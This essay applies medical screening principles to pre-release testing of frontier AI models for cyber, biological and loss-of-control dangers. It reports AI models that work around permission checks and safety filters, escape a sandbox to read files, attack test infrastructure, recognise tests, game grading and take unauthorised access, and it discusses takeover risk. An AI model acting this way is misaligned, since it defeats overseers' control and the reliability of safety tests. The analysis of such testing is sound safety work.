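# Wilson and Jungner's screening principles applied to the testing of frontier AI models

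## What do the 1968 principles and the 2008 review say?

Screening tests people who feel well to find those who may have a disease and need further examination. It can save lives, but it can also turn healthy people into patients for no benefit, so health authorities want good grounds before they begin. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), contains the best-known statement of those grounds, a list of ten principles. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2008) added ten criteria distilled from the many lists other writers had published since.

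Similar questions arise for frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities and tendencies before release, when they have not yet harmed anyone, and a worrying result should lead to safeguards, delay or withdrawal. This is similar enough to medical screening that the medical principles are worth trying here.

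### Screening and diagnosis

Wilson and Jungner defined screening as the presumptive identification of unrecognised disease by tests that staff can apply rapidly, a definition they took from a 1951 American conference. Such a test separates people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. Anyone with a positive or suspicious result goes on to a physician for diagnosis. *Screening programmes* (2020), WHO's guide for European policy-makers, compares this process to a sieve and distinguishes screening from early diagnosis, which means reaching people soon after their symptoms begin.

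Wilson and Jungner saw only a difference of degree between a screening test and a diagnostic test. A screening test has to be quick and easy, so it may have a larger margin of error. Screening differs more sharply from ordinary medical care in who makes the first approach. A patient with a complaint asks a doctor for help, whereas in screening a doctor or a public authority approaches someone who has not complained of anything.

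*Earlier is not necessarily better* (Evans, Thornton and Chalmers, 2011) quotes the epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland, who argued in 1971 that a doctor whom a patient consults does the best possible and is not responsible for gaps in medical knowledge. A doctor who initiates screening does not have that excuse and, they held, should have conclusive evidence that screening can alter the course of the disease in a significant proportion of the people screened. Strong evidence also matters because most people screened do not have the condition, so, as WHO notes, more people can be harmed than can benefit. A false alarm leads to further investigations, some of them risky, and a false all-clear can lead someone to ignore real symptoms.

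Screening for neuroblastoma, a rare cancer of nerve cells in young children, failed even though the test worked. A cheap urine test detected nine out of ten affected children, and doctors knew that children diagnosed before their first birthday did better. Japan began testing all infants at six months in 1985. In the first three years the programme found 337 cases, and 97% of those children were alive in 1990. But after twenty years, as Evans and colleagues recount, there was no evidence that fewer children were dying of the disease. The test had mostly found slow-growing tumours, some of which would have disappeared without treatment, while the fast-growing ones tended to be noticed through their symptoms. Trials in Canada and Germany with about three million children found no benefit, but did find harm from unjustified surgery and chemotherapy. Japan stopped the screening in 2004.

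A screening programme includes choosing whom to test, inviting them, testing them, confirming positive results, providing treatment, and checking afterwards how people fared. WHO considers a programme effective only if all these steps are in place.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Calculating either requires a reference standard, which is an independent and more trustworthy way of finding out who has the condition.

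For a given test the two measures usually pull against each other, and the cut-off decides the balance. Wilson and Jungner give the example of a blood test for anaemia in 100 people, of whom 20 are anaemic:

| Test counts as positive below | Anaemic and flagged | Anaemic but missed | Healthy but flagged | Healthy and cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 g haemoglobin per 100 ml | 19 | 1 | 10 | 70 | 95% | 88% |
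| 10 g haemoglobin per 100 ml | 15 | 5 | 2 | 78 | 75% | 98% |

The higher cut-off misses one anaemic person instead of five, at the price of eight more false alarms.

Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition, here 20%. It is a property of the population, not the test, and it strongly affects a result's predictive value, which is the probability that the result is correct.

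Screening is simplest when the ill and the well form two distinct groups, as Wilson and Jungner expected for some inherited disorders. Blood pressure, however, varies continuously, so whoever sets the cut-off decides who counts as ill. Wilson and Jungner observed that sensitivity and specificity then have no meaning in theory, but they kept the terms because most tests measure a disease only indirectly and with error. They proposed finding a defensible cut-off by treating a random selection of borderline patients and seeing whether treatment helps them.

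Wilson and Jungner generally accepted a fairly high rate of false positives but wanted very few missed cases, because a miss can be a disaster for the individual and can let an infection such as tuberculosis spread. For diabetes, however, they recommended strict criteria, which miss more people, because nobody knew whether treating borderline diabetics did any good. The right cut-off therefore depends on how much harm a miss does and on what treatment achieves.

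### The ten principles of 1968

One disease, phenylketonuria, serves as a standard example of worthwhile screening. Babies with this inherited disorder cannot process phenylalanine, a substance in everyday foods. It builds up in the blood and damages the brain irreversibly, unless a test soon after birth reveals the disorder and the baby gets a special diet. The principles, in their original order, are these:

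1. **The condition is an important health problem.** It need not be common. Phenylketonuria is extremely rare, but the consequences of missing it are grave.
2. **There is an accepted treatment.** For phenylketonuria it is the diet. Lung cancer was a bad candidate: in at least one survey, patients whose cancer showed on an X-ray before they reported symptoms had little or no better prospect of survival than the others.
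3. **Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.** In a 1965 lecture, which appears in the Office of Health Economics' *Surveillance and Early Diagnosis in General Practice* (1966), Wilson warned that following up every positive eye-pressure test for glaucoma would swamp Britain's eye specialists.
4. **There is a recognisable latent or early symptomatic stage.** In a latent stage the condition exists and a test can find it, but it has not yet done harm. Newborns with phenylketonuria are in such a stage. For rheumatoid disease, doctors in 1968 could not reliably recognise one.
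5. **There is a suitable test.** Eye pressure was a poor guide to glaucoma, since one survey found as many patients with normal pressure as with raised pressure.
6. **The test is acceptable to the population.** Proctosigmoidoscopy, an internal inspection of the rectum and lower bowel, can detect pre-cancerous changes but is too unpleasant for general use.
7. **Doctors adequately understand the natural history of the condition**, that is, its course from the latent stage to declared disease. Many years of surveys had established this for tuberculosis. For diabetes and high blood pressure it was still unclear which early changes get worse.
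8. **There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.** By a common blood-sugar criterion, some 16% of adults in one survey had "diabetes", and it was far from obvious that they all needed treatment.
9. **The cost is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole.** A set of nine tests in Cortland County, New York, cost $14.55 a head in 1960. Soon afterwards a British general practitioner was earning about $3 per patient for a whole year's care.
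10. **Case-finding is a continuing process.** One-off "weeks" and "fairs" reach few people, often those at least risk, and they miss everyone who falls ill later.

Phenylketonuria easily meets most of these, and in 1965 Wilson placed it among the conditions that best satisfied his requirements. In the same Office of Health Economics volume, he called the evidence for detecting anaemia "hard", for cervical smears "fairly hard" and for glaucoma "pretty soft", and concluded that medicine was ready to screen for only a few conditions.

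Wilson and Jungner thought the principle on treatment was perhaps the most important, because people gain nothing from learning that they have a condition that early treatment does not improve, and may suffer for knowing. They also warned that once doctors routinely treat the latent stage of a disease, a randomised trial that withholds treatment from some patients looks unethical, and it is too late to learn whether the treatment works. Beliefs about the treatment then pass, in their phrase, into "the realm of folklore".

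### Where the list came from

Much of this was in print before 1968. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization’s Public Health Paper-34*, traces the principles to their American predecessors. The 1951 conference that supplied the definition of screening also produced ten criteria for judging whether a procedure suited community use. Morton Levin published them in 1955, and Schielen finds eight similar to items on Wilson and Jungner's list. In 1961 R. M. Thorner and Q. R. Remein, writing for the US Public Health Service, repeated a shorter set of questions that M. S. Blumberg had published in 1957.

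Wilson toured the United States on a WHO fellowship in 1962 and held discussions with 97 specialists. On 7 July 1965, at Magdalen College, Oxford, he presented ten requirements in their current order, though in less detailed wording. About a third of the 1968 monograph, 48 of 145 pages, reproduces earlier publications, and Schielen concludes that Wilson probably wrote the entire text. The page counts are one historian's rough estimate and have not been independently checked, but the successive lists are plainly similar.

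The ten principles omit some earlier ideas. Levin had put the scientific validity of the procedure first. Thorner and Remein had asked how much anxiety the suspicion of disease causes and how soon the next test would come, since a missed case matters less when another test follows shortly and the disease progresses slowly. Around 1950, other American authors had wanted proof that screening lowers rates of illness and death. Wilson and Jungner discussed the need for such proof at length but did not make it one of the ten.

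### The ten criteria of 2008

It returned in the work of Andermann and colleagues. They reviewed more than 50 lists of screening criteria from the intervening forty years, as a first step towards a guide for decisions on genetic screening. Most of the items overlapped with the 1968 principles. The newer ideas they condensed into ten "emerging" criteria:

- The programme responds to a recognised need.
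- Its organisers define its objectives at the outset.
- It has a defined target population.
- There is scientific evidence that the programme is effective.
- It integrates education, testing, clinical services and management.
- It has quality assurance, with ways of keeping the risks of screening small.
- It ensures informed choice, confidentiality and respect for autonomy.
- It promotes equity and gives the whole target population access.
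- Its organisers plan its evaluation from the outset.
- Its overall benefits outweigh its harms.

The 1968 principles deal mainly with the disease, the test and the treatment, while the 2008 criteria deal with the screening programme. Andermann and colleagues attribute the change to broader trends in medicine and society, including a shift from paternalism to informed choice, the demand for evidence, and a growing concern with cost-effectiveness and accountability. The 2008 criteria do not require a treatment, a latent stage or a suitable test, so they supplement the older list rather than replace it.

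The 2008 criteria come from a three-page review article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, in a series on public health classics, and are its authors' synthesis of what others had proposed. People often cite them as WHO's revision of the principles, which overstates their standing. WHO's European office still printed the ten 1968 principles as the principles of screening in its 2020 guide, alongside newer advice on weighing benefits against harms and running a programme.

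In a later synthesis, *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018) found 41 published sets of principles, including the 2008 set. They merged the 367 distinct principles in these sets into 12, which a panel of screening experts then helped to refine. Six of the 12 concern the screening programme, compared with three of the original ten.

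### From principles to verdicts

The main criticism of the principles is that they are vague. They do not specify how large a problem has to be to count as important, or how many errors a suitable test may make. Andermann and colleagues quote R. J. Pollitt, who complained in 2006 that different countries' policies on newborn screening lacked even broad agreement, although all of them nominally rested on the same ten principles. He saw no generally accepted way of using the principles "as objective decision tools". A programme may also meet every criterion and still face logistical, social or ethical objections.

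Attempts to build such a tool have had to omit many of the criteria. *A New Approach to Objectively Evaluate Inherited Metabolic Diseases* presents a scoring algorithm for choosing which disorders to look for in newborns. It covers the 1968 principles on importance, treatment, latent stage, test, acceptability and natural history. Its designers dropped the other four principles and all the 2008 criteria because they considered them neither clinical nor measurable. The remaining principles are easier to score, but they don't cover cost, facilities, the policy on whom to treat or the need to continue screening over time.

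Wilson and Jungner used the word "principles" for ease of description "rather than from dogma", and hoped that if they seemed dogmatic anywhere, this would stimulate discussion. They had not set out to build a decision tool. Andermann and colleagues cite that passage in their defence and point out that forty years of rival lists are the discussion they had hoped for. The defence is fair, but it does not make the principles easier to apply. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* distinguishes a principle, which expresses a core value, from a criterion, which defines what achieving that value means in practice. Anyone judging a particular programme has to add the criteria and say what evidence would show whether they are met.

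Each criterion can receive one of three verdicts. It is *met* if evidence shows that it holds and has *failed* if evidence shows that it does not. It *cannot yet be assessed* if the observation needed to decide does not exist.

Medicine in 1968 had examples of all three verdicts on whether treatment works better when it starts before symptoms. Early treatment worked better for phenylketonuria. For lung cancer found by X-ray, researchers had compared patients and found that it made hardly any difference to survival. For breast cancer, Wilson and Jungner admitted that they were "still ignorant" of the effect, and at least one large mammography study was under way. A failed criterion is a reason to change or abandon the programme, whereas one that nobody can assess is a reason to carry out the missing study.

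Each condition also needs its own verdict. Wilson argued for this in 1965, when it was fashionable to offer people several tests together, because the evidence could be strong for one disease and weak for another. Developers likewise test AI models for several dangers, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control. A criterion may be met for one of these dangers but not for another.

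## What does it mean to screen an AI model before release?

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published by the American AI company Anthropic, is one of the fuller accounts of how a developer tests a frontier model before release. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

### From near-final model to release

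During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Anthropic tested several and based its final judgement on the version it meant to release and the trend leading up to it. One snapshot was a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers need such a version because a refusal does not show what the model can do. Trying to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it does not always succeed. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions.

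Some tests are automated, meaning that software sets the tasks and scores the answers. In biology, Anthropic used two long exercises in planning how to obtain a dangerous virus, a virology quiz with images, and a task of designing DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies selling synthetic DNA. It decided beforehand which scores would be notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the planning exercises, where the threshold was 0.80, and 0.58 on the quiz, where human experts average 0.22. On the DNA task, it met all the grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far below the threshold. Anthropic doubts that the DNA task shows whether the fragments would work in reality, and plans to drop it.

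In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous output from the model. Anthropic asked experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated its contribution from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for insights that only a few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. With so few raters disagreeing this much, the choice of experts can affect the result.

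An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic sometimes omits these trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. For Mythos 5.1, it reported a related exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two teams included experts on plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the plant disease experts' plans from the general microbiologists', which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But there were only five teams, and all of them had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure what the model added. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without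 the model.

Testing for a propensity, or what a model tends to do unasked, requires other methods. Testers can put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and see what happens. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave its models the hardest problems from a hacking test and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. Both models were tested without their safeguards against cyberattack. Developers also watch how a model behaves while their own staff use it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored.

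Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. It also gave outside evaluators access to versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse, and their findings contributed to the launch decision. One evaluator saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that require extra measures. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as over the lower threshold,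 although it found this hard to establish with confidence. It judged the model to be below the higher one because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

Finally, the developer decides on safeguards and release. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and its classifiers (programs that check requests and answers) block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available to vetted people and organisations.

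A more alarming result can delay a release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level at which a model can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. The most advanced cybersecurity functions were to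 go to a small group of testers first.

### Medical terms and their counterparts

These steps resemble a screening programme, but the counterparts of the medical terms depend on whether the test looks for a capability or a propensity:

| Medical term | When the target is a dangerous capability | When the target is a dangerous propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An ability that would allow serious harm in the wrong hands | A tendency to act harmfully unasked |
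| Latent stage | The model has the ability, but nobody has used it to do harm | The model has the tendency, but has not yet done harm |
| Test | Automated tasks, expert red-teaming, uplift trials | Staged temptations, monitoring of trial use |
| Confirmation | Harder or fresher tasks, expert attempts on real systems | A search for the same behaviour in other settings |
| Treatment | Safeguards, restricted access, removal of the ability, delay | Retraining, monitoring that can stop the model, delay or withdrawal |
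| Patient | The model is tested, for the sake of an attacker's possible victims | The model is tested, for the sake of its users and bystanders |
| Population | Frontier models approaching release | The same models, from the time their developers start using them |

Confirmation is the part of medical screening that AI testing matches least closely. Developers often run both quick and thorough tests on the same model and weigh all the results together, rather than keeping the thorough tests for models that a quick test has flagged. *Evaluation of Screening for Disease* (1961), a summary of Thorner and Remein's monograph, describes two ways of combining tests. In series, a person counts as positive only if every test is positive, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases. In parallel, one positive result is enough, which misses fewer cases but produces more false alarms. Anthropic's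 judgement on the lower biological threshold came close to the parallel arrangement, since the poor result on the DNA task did not outweigh the high scores on the others.

### A wanted ability or a defect

Unlike a disease such as phenylketonuria, the ability to find software flaws is something many people want in a model, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Anthropic's treatment was therefore largely to sort users and requests. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code for anyone, but its safeguards block riskier work. Anthropic has kept this arrangement in its newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted form.

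A capability's danger also depends on who uses it. Anthropic's red-teamers noticed that knowledgeable users caught the model's errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. A model's test result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester specifies the supposed attacker, whereas a doctor can diagnose a tumour without describing a third party. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave the attacker unclear and proposes that they describe the attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

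A bad propensity is more like a disease, because it is a fault in the model that hardly any user would want. But such a fault can be hard to separate from traits users want. Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks to finish the user's task, and users generally value persistence. A propensity can also do harm before release, because developers use their models internally. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions during and after development.

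The risks of cyberattack and biological weapons come mainly from a model's capabilities. Loss of control depends on the model's capabilities, propensities and circumstances. The scenario Anthropic considers requires a system that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and the ability to pursue a goal while concealing what it does. A highly capable model is less worrying if its propensities are harmless, and a model with little capability or access can do little damage even if its propensities are bad.

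### Where patients and models differ

Medical screening is usually for the patient's own good, whereas screening an AI model protects other people, much as testing donated blood for infections protects the recipient. False alarms also affect other people, as when a classifier blocks a security researcher's legitimate request. Anthropic knowingly accepted some false alarms with Fable 5.1, choosing a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, although its safeguards raise fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

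Medical programmes test thousands or millions of people, whereas there are perhaps dozens of frontier models. The Anthropic models tested in 2026 included Claude Mythos Preview in April, Claude Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. In the usual theory of screening, which *Evaluation of Screening for Disease* explains, sensitivity and specificity depend on how much the test values of ill people overlap with those of well people. They stay stable only if the two groups do, and a few dozen models, each different from the last, do not form two stable groups.

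Screening only a few models also has advantages. Developers can spend weeks on each one and compare it with a closely related model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) bases part of its case for low risk on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

Unlike a patient's blood sample, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. This has become more common, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

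Unlike a doctor, the developer makes the subject of the test, and often the test as well. A bad result can stop a product launch, a risk doctors rarely face, so the developer has a financial interest in a reassuring one. It can also train the model on the test material, even by accident. But the developer can remove the model's refusals, go back to an earlier snapshot, and run the same test on identical copies as often as it likes, none of which a doctor can do with a patient.

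Lastly, one model runs as many copies. A fault that screening misses will be in every copy, whereas a missed cancer is a disaster for one patient. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Rare behaviour matters at this scale, because something that happens once in 10,000 responses will happen about 100,000 times in a billion.

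A developer that hosts its model can correct all the copies at once, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Zhang points out that users can copy such a model, train away its safety behaviour and run it where the developer cannot see it. Treatment that depends on the developer's control therefore has to come before release.

### Looking for the healthy

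In their monograph, Thorner and Remein briefly considered screening that aims to identify healthy people, as when an employer fills certain jobs, an army selects recruits or an insurer examines applicants for life insurance. In such cases, they wrote in a remark that Schielen reproduces, "false negatives are very costly while false positives may not be".

A false negative here is an unfit applicant who passes. The army then relies on a soldier who may collapse, or the insurer has to pay out early. A false positive is a fit applicant who fails. That is unfair to the applicant, but the army can usually find another recruit.

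Pre-deployment testing is closer to this case than to ordinary screening because a false negative can expose people to the danger the test missed. A woman whose mammogram misses a cancer may be falsely reassured and delay treatment, but the screening did not expose her to the cancer. When tests miss a dangerous capability, the developer may rely on the results to release the model to millions of people. W. G. Smillie, an early critic of mass screening whom Schielen also quotes, argued in 1952 that if tests flagged 40 people out of 1,000, the ones to think about were the 960 who had been told they were presumably well. False reassurance is the central problem for AI models because it can lead to their release.

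The available tests are better at finding danger than at establishing safety. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang recounts. A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time.

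Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express the asymmetry mathematically. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect, and estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level any test detects. In their model, a test cannot detect a level the system has not reached, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at all levels, the chance of missing a system that exceeds a threshold by a distance *d* is e<sup>−*rd*</sup>, where *r* is the sensitivity. With *r* = 2, the tests miss 37% of systems that are half a unit over the threshold and 82% of those a tenth of a unit over. Systems that have only just crossed the threshold are therefore the most likely of these to pass as safe. Real tests can also overestimate danger, for example when a high score on a quiz does not translate into practical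 help, but the model shows why a negative result is weak evidence near a threshold.

Some developers already act as Thorner and Remein's remark suggests. Anthropic applied its biological safeguards without being certain that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe several companies doing much the same in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

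The remark applies to some dangers better than others. It applies well to loss of control, because extra training against a bad tendency does users little harm if the model never had that tendency. Biological safeguards inconvenience a limited group of researchers, who can apply for an exemption. The remark applies least well to cybersecurity, since defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and a false positive that keeps a useful model from defenders may leave systems open to attack.

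### How the criteria change

Eleven of the twenty criteria apply to AI models unchanged. Four are the 1968 principles on importance, facilities, an agreed policy on whom to treat, and continuing case-finding. The other seven are the 2008 criteria on a recognised need, objectives, evidence of effectiveness, integration, quality assurance, planned evaluation, and benefits that outweigh harms. All eleven concern how a programme is run or how large a problem is, so it matters little whether the subject is a person or a model.

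Seven others need new wording:

| Criterion | Wording for frontier AI models |
|---|---|
| Accepted treatment | There are measures known to reduce the danger, whether they change the model or restrict its use. |
| Latent stage | Testers can find the danger before release or, for a propensity, before internal use. |
| Suitable test | The tests bring out the model's full ability and remain valid if the model recognises them. |
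| Acceptability | Developers, users and anyone whom an accident during testing could affect can accept the tests. |
| Natural history | Researchers understand how the capability or propensity leads to harm, including what attackers and defenders do. |
| Cost | The cost is in proportion to spending on AI development and to the harm at stake. |
| Target population | The programme defines which models it covers, including open-weight models and those in internal use only. |

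The remaining two criteria apply much less to AI models. The first, covering informed choice, confidentiality and autonomy, protects patients who may refuse a test, but developers do not need a model's consent in this sense. Confidentiality still matters for a different reason, since publishing a test in full could help attackers or make the test less reliable for later models. The second, covering equity and access, was meant to ensure that poor or remote patients also benefited from screening. When an AI model goes untested, the people it could harm miss out on that benefit, so the equivalent requirement is that all developers' frontier models undergo comparable tests.

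## Is the danger important, and is its course known?

Four of the twenty criteria concern the danger itself. The 1968 principles require that the condition is an important problem, that it has a recognisable latent stage, and that doctors understand its natural history. The 2008 list adds that the programme should respond to a recognised need. These criteria matter even when the test works well, as Japan's neuroblastoma programme showed.

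### How important is each danger?

Wilson and Jungner judged a condition's importance by its effects on both the individual and the community. Phenylketonuria justified screening because it is so serious for the few who have it. Being overweight, which they thought mild for the individual, might justify screening because of its consequences for the community. Later lists of criteria also define importance broadly. Andermann and colleagues found that newer lists stress serious genetic conditions even if they are rare, and the UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* bases importance on "frequency and/or severity".

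Cyberattack qualifies as an important danger because it is frequent. By 13 November 2026, the American security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU counted slightly fewer, 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

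Attackers exploit few published flaws, and many of the people who look for flaws want them repaired. Cornelißen reports, again from VulnCheck's figures, that the share exploited has stayed at about 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a share of about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI had so far helped people discover flaws more than exploit them.

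But the number of published flaws has doubled, so if 1.4% were exploited in both years, attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws published by mid-November 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Google's threat researchers count far fewer cases, presumably because they define exploitation more narrowly, but they also see a rise. They found 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Neither count measures the damage or shows how many of the attackers used AI, but Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in their operations.

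No biological attack aided by a frontier model is publicly known, so the argument for importance rests on how bad an attack could be and on what models can already do. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices. By February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang recounts. The company warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

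Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding it, and partly reflects the limits of the tests. Some test results are more direct. According to Zhang, OpenAI tested models in August 2025 on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that laboratory biology requires, and the best model scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Medicine screens for some conditions that are rare but grave, which supports testing AI models for the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks. But doctors knew that phenylketonuria was rare and what it did because they had seen children who had it. Nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological attack, so its frequency is unknown rather than low. Its possible severity is less speculative, since natural epidemics have shown how many people a pathogen can kill.

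Loss of control is the most disputed of the three dangers. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. A model that has learned this might also deceive its supervisors.

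Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, presented a detailed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power over the world, and think people can limit that power. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in less critical work, where a tendency to misread instructions would show, before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions. They also expect familiar precautions, such as limited permissions, monitoring and audits, to contain much of the remaining risk.

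The two sides disagree mainly about whether dangerous tendencies would appear early, and whether people could still withhold power from the system when they did. Recent incidents give each side some support. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), notes that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. People discovered these failures while they were still limited, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the argument that people control how much power a system gets is weaker if the system can take access that nobody granted it.

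It is easier to show that people recognise a need for testing. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to Zhang, nearly all the published frameworks set thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California passed a law that year requiring developers to disclose how they manage such risks, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A group of mostly Chinese and European experts, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, shares the concern. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the group calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and it counts loss of control among the catastrophic risks.

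### From training to harm

Wilson and Jungner wanted to know which early changes are pathological and which are normal variation, and whether the pathological ones get worse. They warned against taking tuberculosis, whose early stages researchers had studied for many years, as a model for other diseases.

For a dangerous capability, the course runs from training to the capability, then to someone's access to the model, an attempt to misuse it, and finally harm. Loss of control needs no attacker, since the model itself makes the attempt. Researchers have observed some of these links but not others:

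| Link | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces the capability or propensity | Observed | Observed in tests of knowledge and planning | Observed in tests and internal use |
| Someone gets access to the model, or the model gets access to real systems | Observed | Observed | Observed |
| Someone attempts misuse, or the model acts without permission | Observed | No well-documented public case | Observed on a small scale |
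| Serious harm follows | Observed, though the model's share is hard to isolate | Not observed | Not observed on a catastrophic scale |

A case from early 2026 shows how complicated the cyber chain can be. An autonomous AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Greig recounts that Google saw a group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure. Five more groups had joined in by the end of the week. Between them, they stole data and installed malicious programs, including some that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

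The AI agent in this case was doing security research, and the attackers learned where to look from the disclosure. This is common, as 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A capability can therefore lead to harm even when people use it for good purposes. It is unclear whether the agent made matters worse on balance, since attackers might otherwise have found the same flaw later, when no repair existed.

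It is also unclear how much AI helps the attackers. Google's researchers think it possible that attackers use language models to compare old and new versions of a program, work out what a patch changed, and attack systems that do not yet have it. The researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of published flaws rather than to many previously unknown ones.

Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards a short-term advantage for attackers, but the VulnCheck researcher's view in July was closer to the opposite. The two views may be compatible, because AI can find many flaws for defenders and still speed up attacks on the few that matter.

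In biology, the chain of events is unobserved after an attacker gains access to a model. The attacker has to want to cause mass death, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police, and a model may help with some of these steps but not others. Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps with particular tasks, but nobody can ethically run an experiment on the whole chain.

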